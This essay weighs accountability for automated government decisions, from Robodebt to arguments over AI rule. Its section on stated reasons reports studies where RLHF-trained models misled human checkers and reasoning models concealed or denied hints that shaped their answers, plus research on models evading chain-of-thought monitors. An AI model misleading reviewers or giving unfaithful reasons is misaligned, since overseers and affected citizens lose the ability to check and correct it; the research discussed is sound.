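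Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training can make a model's mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented in 2025, they gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. A common form of training, which rewards answers that people approve of, made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems.

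The models in both studies are well behind today's best, which make fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes mean better decisions in most cases, but they also give reviewers less practice at catching errors. If the council's system were wrong once in 1,000 claims instead of once in 50, the official who checked 46 claims a day would find about one error a month. Staying alert for such rare errors would be hard, and a council might reasonably question whether the review justified the official's salary.

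Green proposes moving the main check from individual decisions to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the justification would have to pass a public review.

The official's 46 checks a day would also be more useful as a random sample of the system's work. At an error rate of 2%, the official would expect to find about five errors in a week. If an update raised the rate to 10%, the official would expect to find 23. The official still could not protect each tenant, but could warn the council within days that errors had increased. Somebody with the power to stop the system would then have to act on the warning, which Robodebt's managers did not do after their pilot.

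### What carries over to advanced AI

Robodebt and the Dutch model were very simple compared with advanced AI. Robodebt mostly did division, and the Dutch model could only score applications. Murray and colleagues point out that Robodebt's simplicity made its harms entirely predictable. An advanced AI system could read payslips, recognise casual work and detect that averaging conflicted with the law. Neither scandal is therefore good evidence that such a system would make the same mistakes, and a careful system might have made far fewer mistakes than the officials did.

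The human failures are much more relevant to advanced AI. Australian ministers wanted savings, senior officials wanted to please them, and junior staff who saw the problem had no power to fix it. A government could put an advanced AI system into the same department under the same pressures. The system could also apply one flawed instruction to hundreds of thousands of people before the first appeal is heard. Relying on people to challenge decisions themselves would still be a weak safeguard, because many will pay a false debt if they no longer have the payslips to disprove it.

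Errors in more capable systems can be harder to detect than Robodebt's. Anyone could show with simple arithmetic that a Robodebt notice was wrong, and stopping the scheme still took more than four years. If an AI system misjudges which families are likely to lose their homes, the error might not be visible in any single case. However, the Australian departments had clear evidence and chose not to act on it, so the delay reflects their motives more than the time an honest department would need.

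In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) thinks that reviewing outputs is the wrong way to seek accountability. He describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials examine a system's results after other people have made the important choices in its design. In his hypothetical example, a city's AI system gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. Someone reviewing its decisions one at a time would find nothing to overrule, as with the parking fines.

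Santoro wants elected bodies and agencies to set limits before a system starts work, covering what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause. He thinks a human reviewer was enough for earlier systems that only gave advice, but this seems to overestimate what a reviewer could do. Robodebt's central fault was also a design choice, and a caseworker who could correct individual debts would have had no power to abandon averaging. Setting limits in advance is still sensible, though the people who set the limits for a system with many aims may not foresee how those aims will conflict.

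### Whether machines leave better records

Defenders of automation can reply that human decisions are hard to oversee too. An official may forget why they refused a claim, or may never have known. A computer can record the facts it used, the rule it applied and the time of the decision. Investigators can also rerun a case with one detail changed, such as the applicant's nationality, which they can't do with an official's memory. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, even the royal commission accepted that automated systems can improve the "consistency, accuracy and transparency" of decisions when governments use them well.

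Robodebt gives this reply some support. Because the same faulty method produced so many debts, the government could identify them as a group, cancel them and refund 381,000 people. The Dutch government has found this much harder, partly because officials had treated families differently and many files were incomplete, and it has had to assess parents' claims one by one.

Digital systems can produce better records, but Schmitz and Bryson note that they do not necessarily produce the records accountability needs or prevent people from altering them later. A department that expects criticism may prefer to buy a system that keeps few records.

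Records of individual decisions also leave out much of what a forum needs to know. Robodebt's calculations could show that the department had averaged someone's income, but not that lawyers had advised against doing so. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Two years later the royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. The crucial evidence was in memos and emails, which some of the people involved had good reason to hide.

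The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and give everyone affected a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that a public body monitor and audit the systems, that departments have a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the government set standards for documenting important decisions and discussions.

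Language models make it harder to test past decisions. A model may give a different answer when investigators run the same case again, and its developer may have withdrawn the version that made the original decision. To keep testing possible, a government would have to preserve the exact model, its instructions and the documents it read for at least as long as people can appeal. It would also need to secure that right in its contract with the developer before the first disputed decision.

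## Reasons that the public can examine

Philosophers use the term "publicity requirement" for the principle that people bound by a decision must be able to learn the reasons for it and contest them. A complete record of the decision does little for these people if they never learn the reasons. A council would fail the requirement if it refused benefit claims by openly drawing lots, because it would have no reasons to give, and it would also fail if it had excellent reasons but kept them secret.

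In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a government that treats everyone as equals must also let them see that it does, because people disagree about what justice requires and tend to misjudge the interests of others. A government meets this requirement of publicity if an ordinary person who makes a reasonable effort can confirm equal treatment. Not every file has to be open, so a court may still protect a child defendant's identity.

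### Two arguments from publicity

Christiano's theory supports an argument against letting machine learning systems, which find patterns in past cases, decide for officials:

1. Officials and courts have democratic authority only if their decisions serve the aims that elected lawmakers chose.
2. People can check this only if each decision rests on reasons that connect it to the law and the facts, and only if they can learn those reasons.
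3. A machine learning system decides by statistical resemblance to past cases, through calculations that nobody can fully explain.
4. So decisions that such a system determines are not fully legitimate by democratic standards.

The third premise fits the Dutch childcare model, which gave officials a score without any grounds. It fits a language model less well, because a language model can cite the regulation and the payslip. Those citations help only if they are the grounds that really produced its answer. The argument is also weaker where the officials being replaced never gave proper reasons either.

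Seth Lazar, another philosopher, reaches a broader conclusion in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024):

1. Opaque computer systems give the people who run them new power over others, or strengthen power they already had.
2. Such power is generally permissible only if its holders follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it.
3. Meeting those standards includes making it possible for reasonably competent members of the community to tell that they are met.
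4. People can tell only if the holders of power explain their decisions, including the tools behind them.
5. So the holders of power owe the community that explanation.

On Lazar's account, a tenant who received her full benefit can still ask how the council decides claims, because the council owes the explanation to the whole community. The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because most people accept jury verdicts that come without explanations. Lazar could answer that the public can watch the trial and knows how the court chose the jurors, so it can examine the procedure even though it never hears the jury's reasoning.

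### One refused claim, explained in three ways

Both arguments require an explanation, but people use that word for at least three things. Suppose a council's AI system refuses housing benefit to a tenant whose bank accounts hold £16,900. The regulations generally exclude people with more than £16,000 in savings. But £1,500 of the £16,900 belongs to the tenant's sister, who asked her to keep it for a family funeral.

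The council could explain to the tenant that the system read her bank statements, added up the balances and compared the total with the limit. She would see that it had counted her sister's money, and she could appeal with evidence that the money wasn't hers.

The council could instead tell her what would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. It could say, for example, that she would have passed the savings test with £900 less. This is short and clear, but it conceals the mistake. It could also harm her, because if she gave away £900 to qualify, the council could treat her as if she still had it.

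The minister, who makes the regulations, would have to justify the policy. The minister might say that public money should go first to people who cannot pay their own rent, and that £16,000 is a reasonable limit. The tenant might agree with the aim but still think the limit is too low, and she could take that argument to her MP.

This case is easy to explain because the system applied a written rule. If a model trained on past claims had refused her claim as likely fraud, a full account of how it worked might contain millions of numbers. A shorter list of the main factors might include her postcode without showing why it should matter.

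### The right to an explanation in EU law

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Lawyers argued for years over whether this gave people a right to have a particular decision explained, because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency had cited trade secrets when the customer asked how it reached its assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex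 formula or a description of every step would not, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" could be important for language models, because a model's explanation of a refusal would have to describe what really happened, not just sound lawful.

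The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them, even if an official made the final decision. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But neither law requires a government to defend the policy behind the decision. The tenant could learn how the system counted her savings, and what smaller sum would have passed, without learning why the limit is £16,000.

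### Pamuk's alternative

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the usual remedies give people some power but make them dependent in new ways. Counterfactual explanations make them dependent on the state. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. With so much at stake, the parents would have to obey, even though they could not question whether the advice made sense. The system's designers would also have chosen which of many possible changes to mention. Human officials give such advice too, but parents can argue with them.

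Disclosing how a model works makes people dependent on experts. Analysts often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and must decide which features of the original to capture. Most citizens, and often officials, cannot judge the result, so they rely on specialists, who may work for the company that sold the system. Those specialists also decide what counts as bias, which is partly a political question.

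Pamuk uses the example of Allegheny County's risk score for reports of child abuse and neglect. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against black or poor families. Pamuk writes that county officials have not defended their aims and trade-offs in a public forum that the affected families could reach.

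Pamuk proposes "system-level justification". The officials who buy and use a system would have to explain publicly why they set it up, what they told it to optimise, how well it does this, and which groups gain or lose. They would defend these choices by appealing to political values such as fairness. Legislators, people at public hearings and protesters could reject the defence. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability, because the officials would face questions and possible consequences.

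One of Pamuk's cases is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, which used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. From a counterfactual explanation, a student might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases, but other students would mainly learn to keep quiet. A list of the phrases that most influenced the decision might suggest bias but would not establish whether it existed. For a system-level justification, the department would have to state how it defined support for terrorism, whether it treated all terrorist groups alike, and how many wrongly revoked visas it would accept to catch one real supporter.

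The British government came closer to giving such a justification in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel A-level exams, which decide university places. An algorithm calculated grades from each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were hurt most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Students protested, the government withdrew the grades within days, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top civil servant left their posts.

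Pamuk uses this case to argue against Lazar, who on her reading holds that legitimacy comes from proper procedure. The algorithm had ministerial authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. People rejected it anyway because it favoured private schools, which was a political judgment about fairness.

The case supports Pamuk's view that legal procedure is not enough, but it gives less support to the idea that justifications empower the public. Students knew what grades their teachers had predicted, so each could see the loss on the day results came out. A tenant has nothing similar to compare an award with. The education secretary also stayed in office for another year. The tenant with £16,900 would not have learned from a justification of the whole system that it had counted her sister's money, so she would also need an explanation of her own case.

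### Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

An explanation is useful for checking a decision only if it describes what produced the decision. Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is "faithful" if it includes what influenced the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If a model changed its answer to C when given the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes some earlier tests in which models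 denied seeing a hint they had used.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 later models whose developers had published their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Across 498 questions and six types of hint, the models varied widely, acknowledging the hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They were less likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user, doing so 53.9% of the time. A caseworker in a benefits office might remark that a claim looks suspicious before asking the system for a recommendation. The system might then recommend refusal and cite a gap in the payslips without mentioning the remark.

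These tests may make models look worse than they would on harder work. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but it may need to write down the steps of a long calculation. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor when the task forced them to reason in writing.

But that protection may be shrinking, because newer models can reason with less writing. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that improvements in basic training made OpenAI's models better at reasoning without writing, and that later training could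 make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI's researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse the loss of revealing reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less revealing through other training. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. This is promising for catching dangerous behaviour, but a forum also needs to know what caused a decision. Reasoning can be highly informative about a decision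 without revealing its cause, since even a well-written excuse for refusing a claim predicts the refusal.

The law could also require models that people can monitor. Writing after a year in which AI agents broke into several companies' computer systems, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not make models more capable if that makes them harder to scrutinize. A government could write the same condition into its contracts and accept a somewhat less capable model whose reasoning its auditors could follow.

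### Officials also rationalise

People are often wrong about their own reasons. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them named its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had not chosen.

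Officials also deliberately hide their reasons. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court rejected his explanation in 2019 because it "seems to have been contrived".

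So it would be unfair to rule out AI systems merely because their explanations can be false. It is more useful to compare how easily a forum can detect false explanations from officials and from AI systems. The Supreme Court relied on emails and memos, which exist because officials have to talk to one another. An AI system that reasons silently might leave no such records. But auditors could rerun an AI system's cases with and without the caseworker's remark, as in the hint experiments. This method works even if every explanation is false, provided that the auditors think of the right thing to vary.

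The public needs to know a system's actual reasons for some decisions more than for others. If the regulations clearly exclude a claim, refusing it is correct whatever prompted the refusal, and a tribunal can check the stated reasons against the law and the facts. But if a system sets next year's housing allowance, many different rates could be defended with respectable reasons. The public would then need to know why the system chose this rate over the others, and could not learn that from good arguments for it.

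### Caputo and Broughel on AI in the bureaucracy

Two American writers disagreed in 2026 about whether AI will make government reasoning easier to examine. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, thinks of bureaucracy as a society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering. He expects AI to improve each of these functions and so help make bureaucracy "scrutable". The economist James Broughel replied in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that this assumes the reasoning an agency displays "is the reasoning it actually used". He thinks incentives shape most decisions before the formal process starts, so if AI makes officials more capable without changing what they want, they will produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

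Broughel's main example is public comment on proposed American regulations. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so its quality suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. With AI, it takes much less of either. Agencies may start to discount all comments, and well-informed people will then have less reason to write them. Even before language models were widely available, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on one 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general.

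Some of Broughel's own evidence complicates his claim that the formal process is mostly for show. When a federal watchdog surveyed 52 offices that write regulations, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. The offices were reporting on themselves and may have overstated the effect of comments, but their answers suggest that public reasons sometimes influence decisions.

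In a note published with the reply, Caputo agreed that better technology might not bring more accountability and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he argued that AI itself could change officials' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. An MP's office with a good AI system could compare every published reason for the housing allowance freeze with the department's own figures, which few MPs have the staff to do now. This could expose careless or inconsistent reasons. A false reason that was given consistently would be harder to detect unless the MP could also obtain the internal drafts, and MPs from the governing party might prefer not to ask for them.

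Broughel wants agencies to answer for outcomes, which would make their sincerity less important. If a department forecast how many evictions a higher allowance would prevent, anyone could later compare the forecast with the number of evictions. They could do this even if an official had quickly written the forecast with an AI system, because the official could not use that system to change the number of evictions. The comparison would be imperfect, since rents and wages also change, and it would not show whether preventing evictions was worth the money.

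## Whether better decisions would give an AI the right to rule

If departments should answer for their outcomes, it may seem to follow that an AI system with better outcomes than any minister should have the minister's job. The argument has three premises:

1. The state exists to serve the goals of the people who live in it.
2. An AI system could serve those goals better than politicians and officials do.
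3. A service should go to whoever performs it best.
4. So an AI system should govern.

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander presented a version of the argument that treats the state as a service provider. The comparison is hard to dismiss because patients don't elect surgeons, and few would accept a worse one in order to have a vote. Defenders of the argument need to show only that AI would do better, not that it would be perfect or that voters are foolish. Suppose one way of governing led to 5,000 fewer evictions a year than another, at the same cost and with no other difference. Anyone who preferred the second would have to justify the additional evictions to the households losing their homes.

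Others expect AI to rule because they see no alternative. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that a developer at a large AI company called this "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option once there was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even if that prediction is correct, it gives AI no right to rule, just as an army doesn't gain the right to rule because nobody can stop it.

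### Rule by experts, from Plato to Brennan

In the *Republic*, Plato argues that the most knowledgeable should govern. He compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. He wants philosophers to rule instead, after training that lasts until they are about fifty. John Stuart Mill proposed a milder version of this idea in 1861, in which educated people would have extra votes.

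Technocracy is rule by people with technical expertise. During the Great Depression, an American movement of that name wanted engineers to run the whole economy. It proposed replacing money with energy certificates, which people could spend on goods priced by the energy used to make them. Even if the engineers had measured that energy correctly, they could not have worked out from the measurements how much of it to use for hospitals and how much for cars.

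The philosopher Jason Brennan made the best-known recent case for "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that a defendant could fairly object to a verdict if the jurors ignored the evidence, because jurors can take away someone's liberty. Voters have similar power over one another, so he argues that people have a right not to be subject to decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. One of his proposals, "government by simulated oracle", is to test voters' political knowledge, record their backgrounds and estimate what the same public would want if it were better informed. An AI system could help with that estimate, but someone would still have to write the test.

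Brennan's principle supports rule by AI less than it may seem to, because it counts against incompetent governments but does not require the most competent one available. Similarly, a patient can object to an incompetent surgeon without having a right to the best one.

### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues that politics must first identify a society's fundamental values, and that the society should then adopt whichever policies best serve those values. He argues that if AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas, such as managing a large economy, it should have the power to do so.

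Sætra did not think that the AI of 2020 was good enough, so he tests the argument on an imaginary "magical decision box". A society finds a box of unknown origin that takes in goals and limits and returns policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra considers five objections to using it:

- **People need politics.** Aristotle thought that people fulfil their nature by taking part in government. Sætra replies that most people do little of this now, and that they could still debate society's values.
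- **A government needs participation to be legitimate.** Sætra replies that people could help to design the system. In a project called WeBuildAI, the people involved in a service that transports donated food helped to design its algorithm, which made the service more efficient and its results seem fairer.
- **Machines are not moral.** Sætra replies that we already let them make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, and that something incapable of morality cannot be corrupted either.
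- **Nobody can understand the decisions.** Politicians can't follow all of their economists' reasoning either, he replies, and they can judge the box by its results.
- **Nobody is accountable.** Sætra would hold the developers responsible, or a human council that gives the system its goals.

In Sætra's wording, the objection about participation is a prediction that people "will not deem" such a government legitimate, and it may be wrong. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and more than 75% of Chinese respondents. But people can accept a ruler who has no right to rule, so a favourable survey would not settle whether the government is legitimate.

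The reply about results assumes that people agree on what a good result is, and they often don't. The reply about accountability is better, because a council that cannot explain the box's policies could still answer for the goals it set and for leaving the box switched on.

Sætra also sets two conditions. People must keep control of society's basic values and direction, and they must be able to supervise the system, step in when it fails and scale it back. He has therefore defended delegation, in which an AI system that met both conditions would hold a large amount of power but have no right of its own to rule. He has since sounded more cautious. In a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that societies always combine some technocracy with some democracy, but that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

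### When the majority wants nothing in particular

Under Sætra's division of labour, people have to tell the machine what they want, but a group may have no clear answer. Suppose three voters must decide how to use £1.7 billion, the estimated cost of linking Britain's Local Housing Allowance to rents again.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Raise the allowance | Build homes | Cut taxes |
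| Ben | Build homes | Cut taxes | Raise the allowance |
| Cara | Cut taxes | Raise the allowance | Build homes |

All three have sensible reasons. Ann is a tenant who needs help now. Ben thinks landlords would raise rents if the allowance went up. Cara wants lower taxes, and if the government must spend the money, she prefers something a later government can easily reverse.

Ann and Cara prefer raising the allowance to building homes. Ann and Ben prefer building homes to cutting taxes. Ben and Cara prefer cutting taxes to raising the allowance. Whatever the government chooses, two of the three voters would rather have something else, so an AI system told to "do what the majority wants" would have no policy to carry out. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

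Whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the voters first choose between the allowance and homes, the allowance wins and then loses to the tax cut. If they first choose between homes and the tax cut, homes win and then lose to the allowance. An AI system that chose the order could therefore get any of the three policies adopted while obeying the majority at every step.

Many choices don't produce cycles. If the only question were how high to set the allowance, and each voter liked a rate less the further it was from their favourite, the middle voter's favourite would beat every other rate. Cycles become more likely when a decision involves several issues at once, as budgets usually do.

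The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and he set four conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. It must place one option above another if everyone does. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Finally, no single person's ranking may always prevail. No rule can meet all four conditions, and because this is a matter of logic, a more intelligent machine could not find one either.

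Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule for combining people's preferences uses only their rankings of the options. An AI system might also estimate how much each policy matters to each person, which would let it avoid the theorem's conclusion. But even perfect measurements of benefit wouldn't determine how the system should combine them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a tax cut was worth 9 to two people and 1 to a third, while a higher allowance was worth 6 to each. Adding up the benefits favours the tax cut by 19 to 18, but giving priority to whoever benefits least favours the allowance.

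Better data about what people want has limits too. Lechterman describes a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo to give each citizen a bot, trained on that citizen's views, which would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. In the writer Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", a government would also learn what people want from their purchases, travel and online activity. Lechterman objects that people's behaviour may show their vices better than their values, since someone who scrolls through bad news until 2 a.m. may wish they didn't. Some preferences are also hateful or mistaken, and people often find that out only by having to defend them to others, which both proposals leave little room for.

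### What AI could still improve

An AI system could still make government much better without settling these disagreements. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political forecasts from 284 experts and reported in 2005 that the experts did worse than simple statistical rules. Better forecasts could change some votes in the example. If Ben learned that landlords would absorb only a tenth of a higher allowance, he might move the allowance up his list, and the cycle could disappear.

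AI could also help people bargain. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that small groups discussing divisive British political questions preferred an AI mediator's statements of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Given what Ann and Ben cared about most, an AI might suggest an option neither had listed, such as raising the allowance only until builders had finished a certain number of new homes. Even a good compromise may not last, because Cara could still try to break up the deal by offering Ann something better.

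Sætra's main example is the AI Economist, a 2020 system that tested tax policies on simulated workers and found some that raised productivity while reducing inequality. Its designers scored each policy by multiplying a measure of equality by a measure of productivity. That formula was reasonable, but a government could give equality twice the weight and get a different best tax. The system was good at finding policies once people had chosen the formula.

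### Whether AI could replace a bureaucracy

The second premise also assumes that AI could do the work of government. The case for this often starts from the economist Herbert Simon's theory of organisations, which *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* summarises. Officials can't examine every possible course of action, predict its consequences perfectly or keep the whole of a complex system in mind, so they "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. In 2025 Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, could remove many of these limits. They imagined a single vast system that could carry out any government task at great speed, but warned that it might be inscrutable and reduce people's freedom.

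Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi disagree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They accept that AI could make many government processes more efficient and perhaps fully automate some, but for three main reasons they don't think it can replace bureaucracy as a whole.

Officials constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration, an American jobs programme, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Such conflicts occur at every level of an organisation, and optimisation can't resolve them because someone must first decide how much weight each goal gets. This is also a problem for Sætra, because if a choice of values can come up in any office on any day, people can't settle all the values in advance and leave only technical questions to the machine.

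Their next reason is that training AI models to perform well on average makes them worse at rare cases. An algorithm may confidently misclassify an unusual family whose case may lead a caseworker to realise that the policy itself needs rethinking. In public consultations, AI is good at grouping thousands of similar comments, but for the same reason it may miss the one that describes a problem nobody knew about.

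Finally, Farrell and Shalizi argue that much of the coordination in a government comes from officials adjusting to one another and adapting rules to local conditions, as well as from orders at the top. Officials' reports to the top are also unreliable. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, and more than 30 million people starved after the central authorities took crops based on those figures. A ruler who relied on AI reports would give officials a reason to feed the AI false information.

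Recent progress has most weakened the claim that AI systems can't handle unusual cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an Axios report from November that "major math and reasoning breakthroughs" had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent. An AI system can't solve an open mathematical problem by repeating what most people have written, so training on past text does not confine these systems to familiar cases. Defenders of AI rule can add that AI only has to do better than officials, who also handle unusual cases badly. An AI system could settle for a good enough option after considering thousands more than a department can, and many AI agents could adjust to one another much as officials do.

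This is a strong reply, but mathematics suits AI unusually well because anyone with the right training, or a computer program, can check a finished proof. A housing policy may take years to show results, and nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats such difficulties as missing-data problems, like those that arise when people don't answer surveys. A more intelligent system can make better guesses about a tenant who never replied, but it can't find the answer in data that nobody collected. It could test a housing policy by introducing it in some areas and not others, but a government can't test a war or a constitution this way.

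So it would be unwise to base the case against AI rule on what AI cannot do. Farrell and Shalizi's point about conflicting goals would hold however much AI improved, but it also applies to human governments. A cabinet has no formula for comparing jobs with immediate relief either, but it has recognised authority to choose between them. People who argue for AI rule on the basis of better results have yet to show that an AI system would have that authority too.

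The argument also depends on AI in government serving the public. Farrell, in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, separates two plans that people often confuse. Supporters of the Department of Government Efficiency wanted AI to make officials obey the people at the top. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Either plan could make a government more efficient, but if officials can no longer resist bad orders, that efficiency mainly benefits whoever gives the orders.

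### Estlund on experts and bosses

Suppose AI overcame all these difficulties and could also work out which goals are right. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in a post for handing off to AIs that reflect on philosophy, because they would be more likely to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make terrible moral errors. This claim would be hard to test, because people would have to grade the AIs' answers by the moral views the AIs were supposed to improve on.

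Knowing the correct answer might not give anyone the authority to impose it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. He asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who understands money much better than you do does not gain the right to run your bank account. Similarly, the best surgeon in the country may not operate on a competent adult who refuses.

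Estlund allows that a person can sometimes gain authority by being the right one to give orders. If a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, the passenger has a duty to obey, even without having agreed to, because refusing would be wrong. A defender of AI rule could say that it would also be wrong to refuse a ruler that would save thousands of lives.

Estlund thinks that a claim to rule needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, but reasonable people disagree about who is wise. If university graduates had extra votes, for example, others could suspect them of biases that nobody had yet identified. Sætra calls objections of this kind "technocrats are people, too" arguments and thinks they apply less easily to computers. But people build the computers, and citizens could reasonably disagree about which company's system to trust,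 who should test it and what should count as passing.

Their objections would be weaker where everyone could check the system's record. If an AI system had predicted every flood for twenty years and then ordered a town to evacuate that night, a resident who stayed would have little reason to object to the order. Estlund's argument is therefore strongest against giving AI authority over a society's goals and weakest against obeying it in an emergency.

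### Raz and authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to AI. His "service conception", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that authorities exist to serve the people under them. One party normally has authority over a person if that person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the party's orders than by relying on their own judgment. Those orders then replace the person's own weighing of the reasons.

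Suppose a doctor chooses the right dose of a drug 80% of the time, while an AI system does so 95% of the time. If the doctor always follows the system, they will be right 95% of the time. If they overrule it whenever they disagree, they will be right only 80% of the time, the same as without the system. To benefit from the system's better judgment, the doctor has to let it replace their own, at least until they have some evidence that the system does badly in a recognisable type of case.

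On Raz's account, a machine could have authority, and a very capable system might have a good deal of it. But its authority would vary by person and subject. A system might have authority over most people on drug safety but none over a pharmacologist who knew more. It would also have none where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, as with choosing whom to marry. In later work Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. A system whose record nobody could check would fail this requirement even if all its decisions were right.

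Raz's test is also harder to apply to the choice that Ann, Ben and Cara face. Each has a reason to accept some common decision, because an endless dispute helps none of them. An AI system could settle the dispute, but so could a vote in an agreed order or a coin toss. The system's greater intelligence gives it no special claim to decide unless it also has better grounds for ranking their interests. Raz's account therefore supports many separate powers for AI, each justified by a record that people can check, but not a general right to rule.

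### Lechterman's perfect politician

Some people have tried to put AI into office through the existing political system. Lechterman gives the examples of Alisa, a chatbot put forward as a challenger to Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM, which a developer in New Zealand created for similar purposes. He points out that politicians also negotiate, manage staff, sit on committees and meet the people their decisions affect. A chatbot could not do these things unsupervised, though he accepts that a more advanced AI agent might be able to.

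Lechterman then imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and can correct for the biases in it. It considers people's preferences but does not have to follow them. It governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good.

The algocrat is a problem for anyone who values democracy only for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for human rights. Lechterman argues that if AI overcame its present faults, anyone who held this view consistently would have to regard handing decisions to the algocrat as "a moral obligation".

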